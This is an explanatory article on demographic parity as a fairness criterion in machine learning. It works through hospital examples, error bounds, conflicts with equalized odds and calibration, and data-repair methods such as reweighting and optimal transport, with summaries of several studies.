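# Demographic parity when outcome rates differ between groups, in healthcare, social services and content moderation

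## What demographic parity requires

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for systems that pick some people out of a population, to offer them something or to look at them more closely. It requires the system to pick the same share of every group. If a hospital's software refers 15% of male patients for a further test, it must refer 15% of female patients. If a city's model sends 3% of native-born benefit claimants to an investigator, it must send 3% of claimants born abroad. Researchers also call it statistical parity or independence. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, count it among the most commonly accepted definitions of fairness in machine learning.

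Many discussions of the criterion start from hiring, lending and university admission, where selection is usually a benefit and records of past decisions may reflect the prejudices of the people who made them. Parity fits less well where a system predicts a fact about a person, such as whether she has a disease, whether her benefit claim contains an error, or whether her post breaks a platform's rules. Such facts can be more common in one group than in another. Prostate cancer is the clearest example, and Makhlouf and colleagues call equal rates of positive predictions "meaningless" for predicting disease.

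### The formula

Write A for a person's group and Ŷ ("Y-hat") for the system's prediction, which is 1 if the system flags the person and 0 if it does not. Demographic parity holds when, for any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

Each side is a selection rate, the share of a group that the system flags. These rates almost never match exactly in real systems, so analysts measure how far apart they are. They either subtract the lowest rate from the highest, which gives 0 at parity, or divide the lowest by the highest, which gives 1 at parity.

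Many users then compare the ratio with 0.8, a threshold taken from the "four-fifths rule" in United States employment law. Under that rule, a lower ratio can serve as initial evidence of discrimination. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the widely used software library Fairlearn, warns that the threshold is not valid outside that setting. Even in employment law, a ratio below 0.8 does not prove discrimination, because a court still needs a causal link between the statistic and the alleged discrimination.

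The formula for demographic parity does not include the true outcome, which statisticians write as Y. Anyone with a list of decisions and each person's group can therefore compute selection rates without finding out who was ill. Adopting parity also requires no assumption about base rates, the share of each group that actually has the outcome. A hospital could adopt it while knowing that a disease is twice as common in one group as in the other. Someone who takes equal selection as the sign of a correct or unbiased system does assume equal base rates, because a correct system selects equally only if the groups have the outcome equally often.

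*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives examples of demographic parity tests in the Netherlands. In its 2025 framework for risk profiling, the country's human rights institute tells assessors to compare each group's share of the flagged people with its share of the population. A 2024 audit of checks on student grants made the same comparison. This "representativity" test is mathematically equivalent to demographic parity. Bargh and colleagues want assessors to look at base rates before drawing conclusions from it.

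### A worked example

When base rates differ between groups, even a test that makes no mistakes violates demographic parity. If 200 of the 1,000 people in one group have a disease and 100 of the 1,000 people in another have it, the base rates are 20% and 10%. A perfect test flags exactly the people who have the disease, so its selection rates are also 20% and 10%. The difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 0.5, well below four fifths.

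Suppose the hospital requires parity and keeps the total number of flags at 300, so that it flags 150 people in each group. Suppose also that its software ranks patients perfectly, with every ill person above every healthy one. These are the most favourable conditions for parity, and they produce the following result.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 200 | 100 |
| People flagged | 150 | 150 |
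| Ill people missed | 50 | 0 |
| Healthy people flagged | 0 | 50 |
| False negative rate (missed people as a share of the ill) | 25% | 0% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged people as a share of the healthy) | 0% | 5.6% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged people as a share of the flagged) | 0% | 33% |

The ranking contained no errors, so all 100 mistakes come from requiring equal selection. Changing the number flagged in each group, while keeping it equal, does not reduce the total. If the hospital flags 200 people in each group, it misses no ill people but flags 100 healthy people in the second group. If it flags 100 in each, it flags no healthy people but misses 100 ill people in the first. Any number in between also produces 100 mistakes, and any number outside that range produces more.

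The hospital can choose which kind of mistake it makes and who bears it. When a flag leads to a cheap and harmless follow-up test, 100 needless appointments may be acceptable if they ensure that nobody is missed. The same choice would put 100 innocent people under suspicion if a flag led to a fraud investigation.

### How much error parity forces

The example is an instance of a general result. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. With p₁ and p₂ for the base rates, and e₁ and e₂ for the share of each group that the system gets wrong in either direction,

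e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

If a system makes no errors in a group, its selection rate there equals the group's base rate. Each ill person it misses lowers the number of flags by one, and each healthy person it flags raises the number by one, so the selection rate differs from the base rate by at most the error rate. Under parity both groups have the same selection rate, s, so e₁ is at least |p₁ − s| and e₂ is at least |s − p₂|. These two distances add up to at least |p₁ − p₂|, so e₁ + e₂ is also at least |p₁ − p₂|.

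In the example, the hospital is wrong about 50 of 1,000 people in each group, so the two 5% error rates add up to exactly the 10-point gap in base rates. Under demographic parity, at least one group must have an error rate of half the gap or more, however good the software is. This holds for every method of reaching parity, including changing the training data.

Serious harm can occur even when the bound is small. If the base rates were 2% and 1%, the bound would be one percentage point, less than the ordinary error of many tests. Yet a perfect ranking that flagged 1.5% of each group would miss 5 of the 20 ill people in the first group, a quarter of them, as before.

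Overall accuracy can mislead in a similar way when the groups differ in size, because Zhao and Gordon's bound weights the groups equally, while an overall error rate weights them by size. If the first group had 9,000 members and the second 1,000, flagging 20% of each would produce no errors in the large group and 100 in the small one. The overall error rate would be 1%, but the small group's would be 10%.

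Approximate parity requires fewer errors than exact parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the inequality in which the minimum total error falls by the size of any remaining gap in selection rates. If the hospital flags 170 people in the first group and 130 in the second, the gap is 4 percentage points. The hospital then misses 30 ill people and flags 30 healthy ones, and the two error rates sum to 6%.

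In these results, "error" means disagreement with Y, which in practice is usually a recorded outcome, such as a diagnosis on file. If the record is wrong about a person, a system that disagrees with it may be right.

### Equalized odds and calibration

Other fairness criteria take the outcome into account. One is equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It requires the false negative rate and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. Among ill people, the chance of being flagged is then the same in every group, and likewise among healthy people. A perfect test always satisfies equalized odds, because both of its error rates are zero in every group.

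Parity and equalized odds can hold together only in special circumstances. Let t be the share of ill people that the system flags and f the share of healthy people that it flags, both equal across groups as equalized odds requires. The selection rate in the first group is then p₁t + (1 − p₁)f, and in the second p₂t + (1 − p₂)f. Subtracting one from the other leaves

(p₁ − p₂)(t − f).

Parity requires this product to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or t equals f. If t equals f, the system flags ill people at the same rate as healthy people and is useless as a predictor.

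A lottery has this property. If the hospital picks 150 people at random from each group, it flags about 15% of the ill and 15% of the healthy in each group, so both criteria hold. It also misses about 170 of the 200 ill people in the first group and 85 of the 100 in the second.

Bargh and colleagues describe a less extreme case in which a hypothetical bank shortlists mortgage applicants from two groups. A third of the first group and a tenth of the second would repay on time. The bank shortlists 30% of each group, including 70% of those who would repay on time. To keep both rates equal across the groups, it has to shortlist 10% of those who would not repay on time in the first group and about 26% in the second.

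The same product gives the gap in selection rates when a system satisfies equalized odds instead. Since t and f both lie between 0 and 1, this gap can never exceed the gap in base rates, as Zhao and colleagues prove for their own method. A test that catches 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in both groups would select 24% of the first group and 17% of the second. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would see a 7-point disparity, even though the test has the same error rates in both groups.

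A risk score is calibrated across groups when people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome in each group. For example, among people with a score of 30%, the same proportion turn out to be ill in both groups. The score satisfies parity when each value is equally common in both groups. A score can meet both conditions only if the groups have equal base rates, because a group's base rate is the average of the illness rates at each score, weighted by the share of its members with that score. Calibration makes the illness rates equal and parity makes the weights equal, so the averages must also be equal.

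*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) catalogues such conflicts and makes clear that even a score that predicts nothing does not avoid this one. Giving everybody a score of 15% satisfies parity, but that score corresponds to an illness rate of 20% in the first group and 10% in the second.

This result is about the score, and a hospital could keep a calibrated score while equalizing its decisions with a different cut-off for each group. A flag would then mean something different in each group. In the worked example, everyone flagged in the first group is ill, compared with two thirds of those flagged in the second. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the most useful decision rule under parity generally has to use a person's group twice, to estimate the risk and to set the cut-off.

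Equalized odds and calibration also conflict with each other when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. This conflict caused the field's best-known public dispute, over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica correctly reported in 2016 that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied, also correctly, that defendants rated high risk were rearrested at about the same rate in both groups.

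An organisation has to decide which inequality matters for its purpose. According to the online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics*, it makes sense to compare selection rates if the decision itself is the benefit or the burden, as with a job interview or a fraud inspection, and error rates if the harm lies in a wrong decision.

Conditional demographic parity falls between these positions. It requires equal selection rates only among people who share some legitimate characteristic. Suppose the disease in the example affects 30% of people over 60 and 5% of younger people in both groups. If 600 members of the first group and 200 members of the second are over 60, the base rates are 20% and 10%. The perfect test fails plain parity but satisfies the conditional version, because it flags 30% of people over 60 and 5% of younger people in each group.

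In the standard real example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, men had a higher overall admission rate than women, but women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. Fairlearn's guide reports that only four of the 85 departments showed a bias against women, while six showed a bias against men.

The weak point of conditional demographic parity is the choice of characteristic. An organisation that chooses the characteristic itself can explain away a disparity it should answer for, so Makhlouf and colleagues would leave the choice to legal or subject experts.

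### The objection about who is selected

Early objections to parity went beyond lost accuracy. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) acknowledged that parity has attractions. Under parity, knowing which decision a person received gives no information about her group, and a system cannot reintroduce group membership through a proxy such as a postcode. But they objected that a system can satisfy parity and still treat individuals in a way they called "blatantly unfair", because parity does not restrict which members of a group the system selects.

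In the first of their three illustrations, the most talented students in one community go into engineering and the most talented in another go into finance. An employer who knows only the second community recruits finance students from both in equal proportion, and so misses the best candidates from the first community.

In the second illustration, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority, meets its quota, and later uses their poor performance as a reason to stop hiring from that group. Dwork and colleagues cite a milder version from practice, in which auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates, but the firms take little care to invite the strongest ones.

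Demographic parity between whole groups does not guarantee parity between their subgroups. For example, an advertiser can show an advertisement to equal shares of two groups while choosing people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who are unlikely to want it in the other.

Hardt and colleagues added that this can happen without ill will. If the training data contain few members of one group, a system may learn to pick qualified people from the other group but pick almost at random from the underrepresented one. In the worked example, the hospital could flag the 150 sickest people in the first group and choose 150 people at random in the second, who would include about 15 ill people and 135 healthy ones. The selection rate would still be 15% in both groups, so an audit of parity would miss the problem, but an audit of equalized odds would detect it because the false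 negative rates would be 25% and about 85%.

Their other objection was that parity forbids the perfect predictor whenever the outcome is correlated with group membership. Such a predictor, they wrote, "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". The argument is strong in their example, where the outcome is whether a borrower defaults, because the bank eventually finds out. It is weaker when the outcome records somebody's judgment. A system that perfectly predicts which applicants past managers hired will reproduce those managers' mistakes.

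The objection about who is selected does not depend on the quality of the outcome data in this way. Selecting people at random from one group and carefully from the other is a poor policy even if both groups have the same base rate.

### Why a recorded rate may differ

Whether demographic parity is appropriate therefore depends on what a difference in the data means. Suppose hospital files show a disease in 20% of one group and 10% of another. This difference could have three broad explanations, and more than one can apply at the same time.

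The disease may really be twice as common in the first group, because of age, inherited risk or biology, and the files may be accurate. Selecting the same share of each group then means missed patients, needless referrals, or both, in the numbers given above.

The groups may instead differ in how often illness is recorded. Perhaps 200 people are ill in each group, but doctors have diagnosed only half of those in the second. A system that predicts recorded diagnoses perfectly will then flag 100 people in the second group and miss the other 100, and the data will not show these errors. Raising the second group's selection rate to 20% could help if the extra flags reach undiagnosed people rather than healthy ones, but parity does not guarantee this.

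Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem in other fields. Credit files that count only loans from formal banks understate how reliably immigrant communities repay where informal lending is common. Arrest data overstate crime in groups that the police arrest more readily for the same conduct. Gaps in the sample cause similar problems, since a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

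Finally, the outcome may differ because of past injustice. Suppose a city confined the first group to housing beside a smelter for two generations, and that group now has twice the rate of lung disease. The files are accurate, and the 200 patients are ill. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias and distinguish it from statistical bias because better measurement would not remove it.

Whether equal selection is the right remedy depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to treatment, flagging only 150 people in the first group would withhold care from 50 of the people whom the city harmed. If it leads to a penalty or a refusal, the case for equal rates is stronger, but it is a moral or legal case rather than a claim about accuracy.

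In all three situations the files contain the same figures, 20% and 10%, and a system trained on them can make the same predictions. Hardt and colleagues proved a related limit. Fairness tests that use only predictions, groups and outcomes, including their own, cannot distinguish between some situations that call for different judgments about fairness. To learn which explanation holds, an investigator needs evidence from outside the files, such as a blood test for a random sample of each group or a history of where its members have lived.

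## How data are repaired to equal outcome rates

A model trained on the hospital's files learns that the disease is twice as common in the first group, so it selects a larger share of that group. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, distinguishes three places where engineers can intervene: the training data, the training procedure and the finished model's outputs. Data repair changes weights, labels or features in the training data so that group membership no longer predicts the outcome or the features. Engineers can then train any kind of model on the repaired data. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* that many companies would find it too intrusive to change the model itself or explain how they chose it.

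### Changing labels and weights

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, by Kamiran and Calders (2011), describes several methods that start by measuring the difference between two groups' rates of positive labels. In a small example, four of five men and two of five women got the job they applied for, a difference of 40 percentage points. Kamiran and Calders found that a model trained without the column that records sex can still discriminate, because other features carry the same information.

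Relabelling, also called "massaging", changes some of the labels. A ranking model first scores how likely each person is to have a positive label. The method then turns the lowest-scoring positives in the group with the higher rate into negatives, and the same number of the highest-scoring negatives in the other group into positives, until the rates match. In the job example, one man and one woman would change labels, leaving three of five positive in each group. In the hospital's files, 50 ill people in the first group would become "healthy" and 50 healthy people in the second would become "ill". The training data would then contain the same 100 errors that equal selection produced in the worked example.

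Reweighting leaves every label as it is and changes how much each person counts in training. Amsterdam chose this method for its welfare fraud model. The weight for each combination of group and label is

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The numerator is the share of all people who would have this combination if group and label were unrelated. The denominator is the share who actually have it. Combinations that are more common than expected therefore get a weight below 1, and rarer ones get a weight above 1. The calculation below uses the hospital's two groups of 1,000, with base rates of 20% and 10%.

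| | People | Actual share | Expected share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, ill | 200 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 150 |
| First group, healthy | 800 | 0.400 | 0.425 | 1.06 | 850 |
| Second group, ill | 100 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 1.50 | 150 |
| Second group, healthy | 900 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.94 | 850 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 15%. An ill person in the second group counts twice as much as an ill person in the first.

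The formula simplifies to P(label) / P(label | group), so an ill person's weight is the overall base rate divided by their group's base rate. The weights therefore depend on the groups' sizes. If a tenth of the patients belonged to the first group, the overall base rate would be 11%, and ill people would have weights of 0.55 in the first group and 1.1 in the second. If nine tenths belonged to it, the overall rate would be 19% and the weights would be 0.95 and 1.9. The larger group's weights stay close to 1, so most of the adjustment falls on the smaller group.

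Some learning methods cannot use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders duplicate records with under-represented combinations of group and outcome and delete records with over-represented ones. They choose the records either at random or by preferring borderline cases, which they identify with a ranking model. In their experiments, relabelling and borderline sampling reduced discrimination most effectively, with minimal loss of accuracy.

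They designed these methods for data that they assumed to be wrong or legally unusable. One example is an employment bureau whose records favour white men for senior posts. Another is a survey of hospitals in which one interviewer diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, so patients in that interviewer's region look more anxious. They write that using the method there makes explicit an assumption that differences in labelling habits are a likelier explanation than differences between patients. They also include cases where the difference is real. For example, male drivers had more accidents, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less. These reasons don't apply to a hospital with accurate records and no legal duty to ignore the difference.

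### Changing the features

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, change the features and leave the labels as they are. When a system selects two groups at different rates, its selections reveal some information about who belongs to which group. Suppose it selects 10% of a minority and 12.5% of the majority, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. Guessing "majority" for everyone selected and "minority" for everyone else would be wrong for 10% of the minority and 87.5% of the majority. The average error is 48.75%, slightly better than a coin toss. In general, the average error at the threshold is 1/2 − β/8, where β is the minority's selection rate. If nobody can guess the group from the features with an error that low, no model that uses only those features and selects the minority at rate β can have a ratio of minority to majority selection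 rates below four fifths.

Their repair makes the guess impossible, one feature at a time. It ranks each person within her own group, looks up the value that each group has at that rank, and gives her the median of those values. In symbols, a person in group x with value y receives

ȳ = F_A⁻¹(F_x(y)),

where F_x(y) is her rank within the group, as a fraction from 0 to 1, and F_A⁻¹ converts a rank into a value on the common "median" distribution A.

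Feldman and colleagues illustrate the repair with invented scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Women have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 were each two standard deviations above their group's mean, and both now have 625. The order within each group stays the same, so a college can still prefer the stronger applicants in each group. Under a similar rule in Texas, the state university admits the top tenth of every high school class.

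When a feature measures the outcome well, the repair can remove useful information. Suppose the hospital has a blood marker that ranks patients perfectly. After the repair, patients at the same rank in their respective groups have the same value. At ranks 101 to 200, everyone in the first group is ill and everyone in the second is healthy, but the repaired marker no longer distinguishes them, so the hospital makes the same 100 mistakes as in the worked example. Feldman and colleagues remark that lower accuracy may be desirable if the original accuracy came from past discriminatory decisions. That reason does not apply here, because the accuracy came from a blood test.

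Feature repair offers a stronger guarantee than reweighting. If repair gives the features exactly the same joint distribution in both groups, every model that uses only those features selects both groups at the same rate. Reweighting makes the labels independent of group in the training data, but a model trained on the reweighted data may still select the groups at different rates.

To keep this guarantee, the hospital must also repair the features of every new patient, which requires knowing her group. Many organisations lack that information. American rules, for example, generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race or sex. Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, therefore propose using the same transformation for everyone. It requires only the distribution of the features in each group of the wider population, for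 instance from a census, but it assumes that the organisation's own data are an unbiased sample of that population.

### Optimal transport and partial repair

Repairing features separately can leave combinations of features that reveal a person's group. For example, age and blood pressure might each have the same distribution in both groups but rise together in only one. Del Barrio and colleagues address this with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another while moving the data as little as possible. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the square root of the smallest average squared distance the data must move. The repair moves every group onto the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein distance from the groups, weighted by their size.

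With a single feature, the barycentre is the weighted average of the groups' values at each rank. For two equal groups, it is the same as the median distribution. When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's data change most, as with the weights. If men made up only a fifth of the students in the SAT example, the common mean would be 520 instead of 475. The men's scores would rise by 120 points on average and the women's would fall by 30.

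Del Barrio and colleagues justify this target with a limit on the accuracy that total repair can cost. Write π₀ and π₁ for the two groups' shares of the population, and W₀ and W₁ for the Wasserstein distances between each group's original and repaired data. Compare the best possible model on the repaired data with the best possible model that knows both the original features and the group. The additional error is at most

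2√2 × K × √(π₀W₀² + π₁W₁²),

where K measures how sharply the chance of the outcome changes with the features. Moving both groups to the barycentre makes the expression under the root as small as possible. This is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be much smaller, and del Barrio and colleagues treat it as a guide to choosing a target and not as a forecast.

Total repair can reduce accuracy by more than an organisation will accept, so Feldman and colleagues also offer a partial version. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each value moves towards the common distribution. If λ is 0.5, the man's score rises from 500 points to 562.5 and the woman's falls from 750 to 687.5.

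Del Barrio and colleagues found a weakness in this compromise. Suppose one group's values all lie between 10 and 11 and the other's between −11 and −10. If every value moves 95% of the way to the common distribution, the first group lies just above zero and the second just below it. The two groups are now very close but still do not overlap, so a model can identify every person's group.

Random repair is an alternative that gives each person the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise leaves the original. The groups' distributions then overlap by at least λ. For any given model, the expected error is a weighted average of its error on the original data and its error on the repaired data, so the effect of each increase in λ on error is easy to estimate. However, two people with identical records can be assigned different values by chance.

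### A controlled test of reweighting

Real data rarely show who a repair harms, because the labels needed to identify errors may themselves be biased. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reweighting is not Harmless* by simulating patients whose true outcomes they knew.

Each simulated dataset contained 10,000 people in two groups. About 10% of group B had the outcome in every condition. In group A, the rate was 7%, 10% or 13.5%, and the group made up either a fifth or half of the people, which gave six conditions. Three other variables influenced the outcome and had the same distribution in both groups. The team generated 3,000 datasets for each condition. On each dataset, it trained two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network, once with Kamiran and Calders' weights and once without. Each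 model trained on 7,000 people and classified the other 3,000, flagging anyone with a predicted risk above 50%.

Reweighting made almost no difference when the groups had the same prevalence. When prevalence differed, it roughly halved the gap in selection rates under logistic regression, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points where group A had the higher prevalence and from 3.8 to 1.7 where group A had the lower prevalence. It also brought the groups' false negative rates closer together. A hospital that compared only selection rates and false negative rates would conclude that the repair had worked.

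Where the minority had the higher prevalence, reweighting raised the share of its ill members whom the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The model had missed a smaller share of the ill in the minority than in the majority, and reweighting narrowed this gap from about 10 percentage points to about 2. Roughly three quarters of the narrowing came from worse detection in the minority, and the rest from better detection in the majority.

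The cost to the higher-prevalence group depended heavily on its size, as the results for logistic regression show.

| Size of the higher-prevalence group | Change in selection rate (points) | Change in false negative rate (points) | Additional missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowed gap due to its own losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | −1.5 | +6.1 | 82 | 74% |
| Equal (50%) | −0.9 to −1.0 | +3.6 to +5.3 | 48 to 53 | 42% |
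| Majority (80%) | −0.4 | +2.0 | 20 | 15% |

Small groups can also gain the most. When the minority group had the lower prevalence, its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2.0 points.

With every model, reweighting raised the false negative rate of the group with the higher prevalence, and the rise was larger when that group was the minority. The rise ranged from 3.9 points with gradient boosting to 6.2 with one of the logistic regressions when the minority had the higher prevalence, and from 1.4 to 2.3 when the majority did. When the minority had the higher prevalence, the decision tree's false negative rates in the two groups differed by only 0.3 points without weights. Reweighting increased the difference to 4.3 points, to the minority's disadvantage.

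Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every model and condition. Among 10,000 people, logistic regression missed about 16 more cases in the minority of 2,000 and about 17 fewer in the majority of 8,000, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

### Why small groups bear most of the cost

Training a model with the weights multiplies the predicted odds of illness by a fixed factor in each group. In the hospital's first group, ill people have a weight of 0.75 and healthy people 1.06, so the factor is 0.75 divided by 1.06, or about 0.71. In the second group it is 1.5 divided by 0.94, or about 1.59. A patient in the first group whose true risk is 55% therefore gets a predicted risk of 46%, and one in the second group whose true risk is 40% gets 51%. If the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, it flags the second patient and misses the first, who is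 more likely to be ill.

The factor for each group equals the odds of illness in the whole population divided by the odds in that group. Expressed in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which statisticians call the logit, reweighting shifts everyone's predicted risk in group g by

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | G = g).

Repairing the data moves each group towards the overall prevalence. A larger group moves less because it largely determines that prevalence. In the simulations, the higher-prevalence group's shift was −0.26 when it was the minority, between −0.16 and −0.18 when the groups were equal in size, and −0.07 when it was the majority. Under the hospital's rule of flagging anyone above 50%, a person in that group would need a true risk of about 56%, 54% or 52%, respectively, to be flagged.

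The number of missed cases depends on more than the size of the shift. Among equal groups, one with 10% prevalence lost more detected cases than one with 13.5%, although their shifts were similar. Ionescu and colleagues explain that more of the first group's cases lay near the cut-off, where a small reduction in predicted risk turns a detected case into a missed one.

The same formula explains why reweighting only halved the gap in selection rates. The simulation set a difference of 0.7 in log-odds between two people who were alike in everything except their group. But the groups' overall prevalences, 13.5% and 10%, differ by only about 0.34 in log-odds, because the other variables spread individual risks widely. The weights remove only this 0.34, about half of the 0.7. Closing the remaining gap would have required larger shifts and probably more missed cases in the higher-prevalence group.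 Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that some error was unavoidable, but it does not determine how that error is divided between the groups. Under reweighting, the division depends largely on the groups' sizes.

Ionescu and colleagues state most of the limits of these results themselves. They simulated two groups, one outcome, one cut-off and one method of reweighting, and did not test real data or compare reweighting with other remedies. The formula for the shift is exact only for a correctly specified logistic regression with plenty of data. Their models also received group membership as an input, and the other variables carried no information about it. Hospitals often remove race from their models, in which case correlated features carry the difference and the effect may be less predictable. The simulated models also gave a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen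 healthy one 93% to 96% of the time. Few clinical risk models predict this well, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

The most important condition is that the labels were accurate. If a group's cases go unrecorded, as may happen with postpartum depression, its prevalence appears lower than it is, and reweighting raises its predicted risk. Ionescu and colleagues would use the method only where the groups should have equal selection rates and there is evidence that bias has raised one group's rate and lowered the other's. They also advise checking each group's error rates before and after. Where the aim is equal false negative rates, they suggest that a separate cut-off for each group may achieve it without making selection rates equal, though they have not tested this.

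### Equal rates from biased labels

Hiring can meet the conditions that Ionescu and colleagues set, but the repair has a different problem there. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used data from an audit study in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Résumés for the same job showed comparable skills and experience but different ages. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Because the résumés were otherwise equivalent, employers who ignored age would have called back equal shares of each age group, so equal base rates are the right target here.

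Sariola and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network to imitate the employers. For the version with repaired data, they randomly deleted older applicants who had not received a callback until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model then selected the top 16% of a separate test set. They measured discrimination as the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive gap means the model selects younger applicants who should not have received a callback more often than older ones.

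The result depended on which labels were used for testing. When tested against the employers' decisions, the repair appeared to overshoot and favour older applicants. Sariola and colleagues then corrected the test labels as well. They estimated how much being younger would have changed each applicant's chance of a callback, and used these estimates to choose which younger applicants would lose a callback and which older ones would gain one, until the callback rates were equal. Against the corrected labels, the same model favoured younger applicants. The random forest produced the following gaps.

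| Training data | Test labels | Gap in false positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Employers' decisions | +3.8 |
| Equal base rates by deletion | Employers' decisions | −3.1 |
| Equal base rates by deletion | Corrected | +4.2 |
| Corrected labels | Corrected | +1.7 |

For the neural network, the gap after deletion and with corrected test labels was 9.5 points.

Deleting records failed because it equalized the number of callbacks without changing who received them. If an employer had rejected an older applicant because of her age, her record was either deleted from the training data or kept as a rejection. The model could still learn the pattern behind such decisions. Dwork and colleagues' objection that parity does not restrict who is selected therefore applies to training data too.

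The test labels hid the problem for a related reason, which Sariola and colleagues illustrate with an example. Suppose each age group has 100 applicants without a callback, and a model wrongly selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older, a gap of 10 percentage points. Now suppose that another 20 younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and that 20 of the 100 older applicants should have had callbacks. The model selected 15 applicants from each of these groups of 20. With the labels corrected, it wrongly selects 45 of 120 younger applicants and 5 of 80 older ones, a gap of about 31 points.

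More discrimination in the data made the illusion worse. When the team removed enough callbacks from older applicants to double the original difference, the random forest trained on equal base rates showed a gap of −3.8 points measured against the employers' decisions and +13.3 measured against corrected labels. In another test, they made Spanish, which employers valued, much more common among younger applicants, as it might be in non-experimental data. In the most extreme version, the neural network's gap went from −11 to +27 points.

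The direction of these findings is more convincing than their exact size. The corrected labels are estimates, since nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback. The best result in the table comes from a model trained on labels that the team corrected in the same way as the test labels, which gives that method an advantage. All the models predicted callbacks poorly, ranking an applicant who got a callback above one who didn't less than 60% of the time. The team equalized base rates only by deletion and left reweighting for later work. But Kamiran and Calders' weights also leave every label unchanged, so they cannot correct an individual decision either.

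### Repair within strata

Researchers in data repair have their own reply to the charge that it erases real differences. They divide people by a characteristic that may legitimately affect the decision and repair the data separately within each stratum. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, define data as fair when

X ⊥ S | U,

that is, when the features X are independent of the protected group S among people with the same value of the legitimate characteristic U. A model that uses only features repaired in this way satisfies conditional demographic parity.

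Langbridge and colleagues' main example is a standard American income dataset, with college education as the legitimate characteristic. If white people in the data have college degrees more often than others, the researchers call this structural unfairness and regretfully leave it uncorrected. If a model predicts higher incomes for white graduates than for other graduates, the researchers treat that as unfairness in the model and try to remove it.

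The same principle applies to weights. In the earlier variation on the hospital example, the base rates differed only because the first group was older. Within each age band, group and illness are unrelated, so every weight equals 1 and the repair changes nothing. Reweighting the same files while ignoring age would have applied the weights of 0.75 and 1.5 and lowered the first group's predicted risk for no good reason.

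Langbridge and colleagues also address the shortage of data on protected characteristics. They design the repair on a small set of people whose group they know, and then apply it to a larger archive. With gender as the protected characteristic, they used 10,000 people from the income data to repair the ages and working hours of another 35,222, treating people with and without a college education separately. They measured how much each feature depended on gender, with zero meaning that men and women have identical distributions. In the archive, this measure fell from 1.31 to 0.37 for working hours and from 0.55 to 0.31 for age. These figures do not show how much useful information the repair removed. The method also requires the group of each person in the archive, or a good estimate of it.

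A second paper by Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport*, calls differences that come from the legitimate characteristic "explainable" and those that come from the protected group "illegal". Because the repair leaves the explainable differences in place, it changes the data less than an unconditional repair.

Repair within strata works only if the data include the characteristic that explains the difference in rates. If the disease were twice as common in the first group at every age because of an unrecorded inherited risk, repair within age bands would still push the two groups' rates together. Stratifying does not correct biased labels either. In the audit study, the older and younger applicants already had equivalent qualifications, so dividing them by education would have left the employers' preference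 for younger people in every stratum.

The strata can become too small. One protected and one legitimate characteristic with two values each produce four subgroups, and ten such characteristics produce 1,024. Suppose a stratum contains 20 members of a minority, and the true base rate is 15% for everyone in it. On average, three of the 20 will be ill. If two happen to be ill, each gets a weight of about 1.5, and if four are, each gets about 0.75. The same weights corrected a twofold difference between the hospital's groups, but here they would correct a difference that does not exist. The second paper's remedy is to collect data on each subgroup until additional people hardly change the estimate of its distribution. A single hospital may not have enough people with a rare combination of characteristics to do this.

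## Diabetes screening, where disease rates really differ

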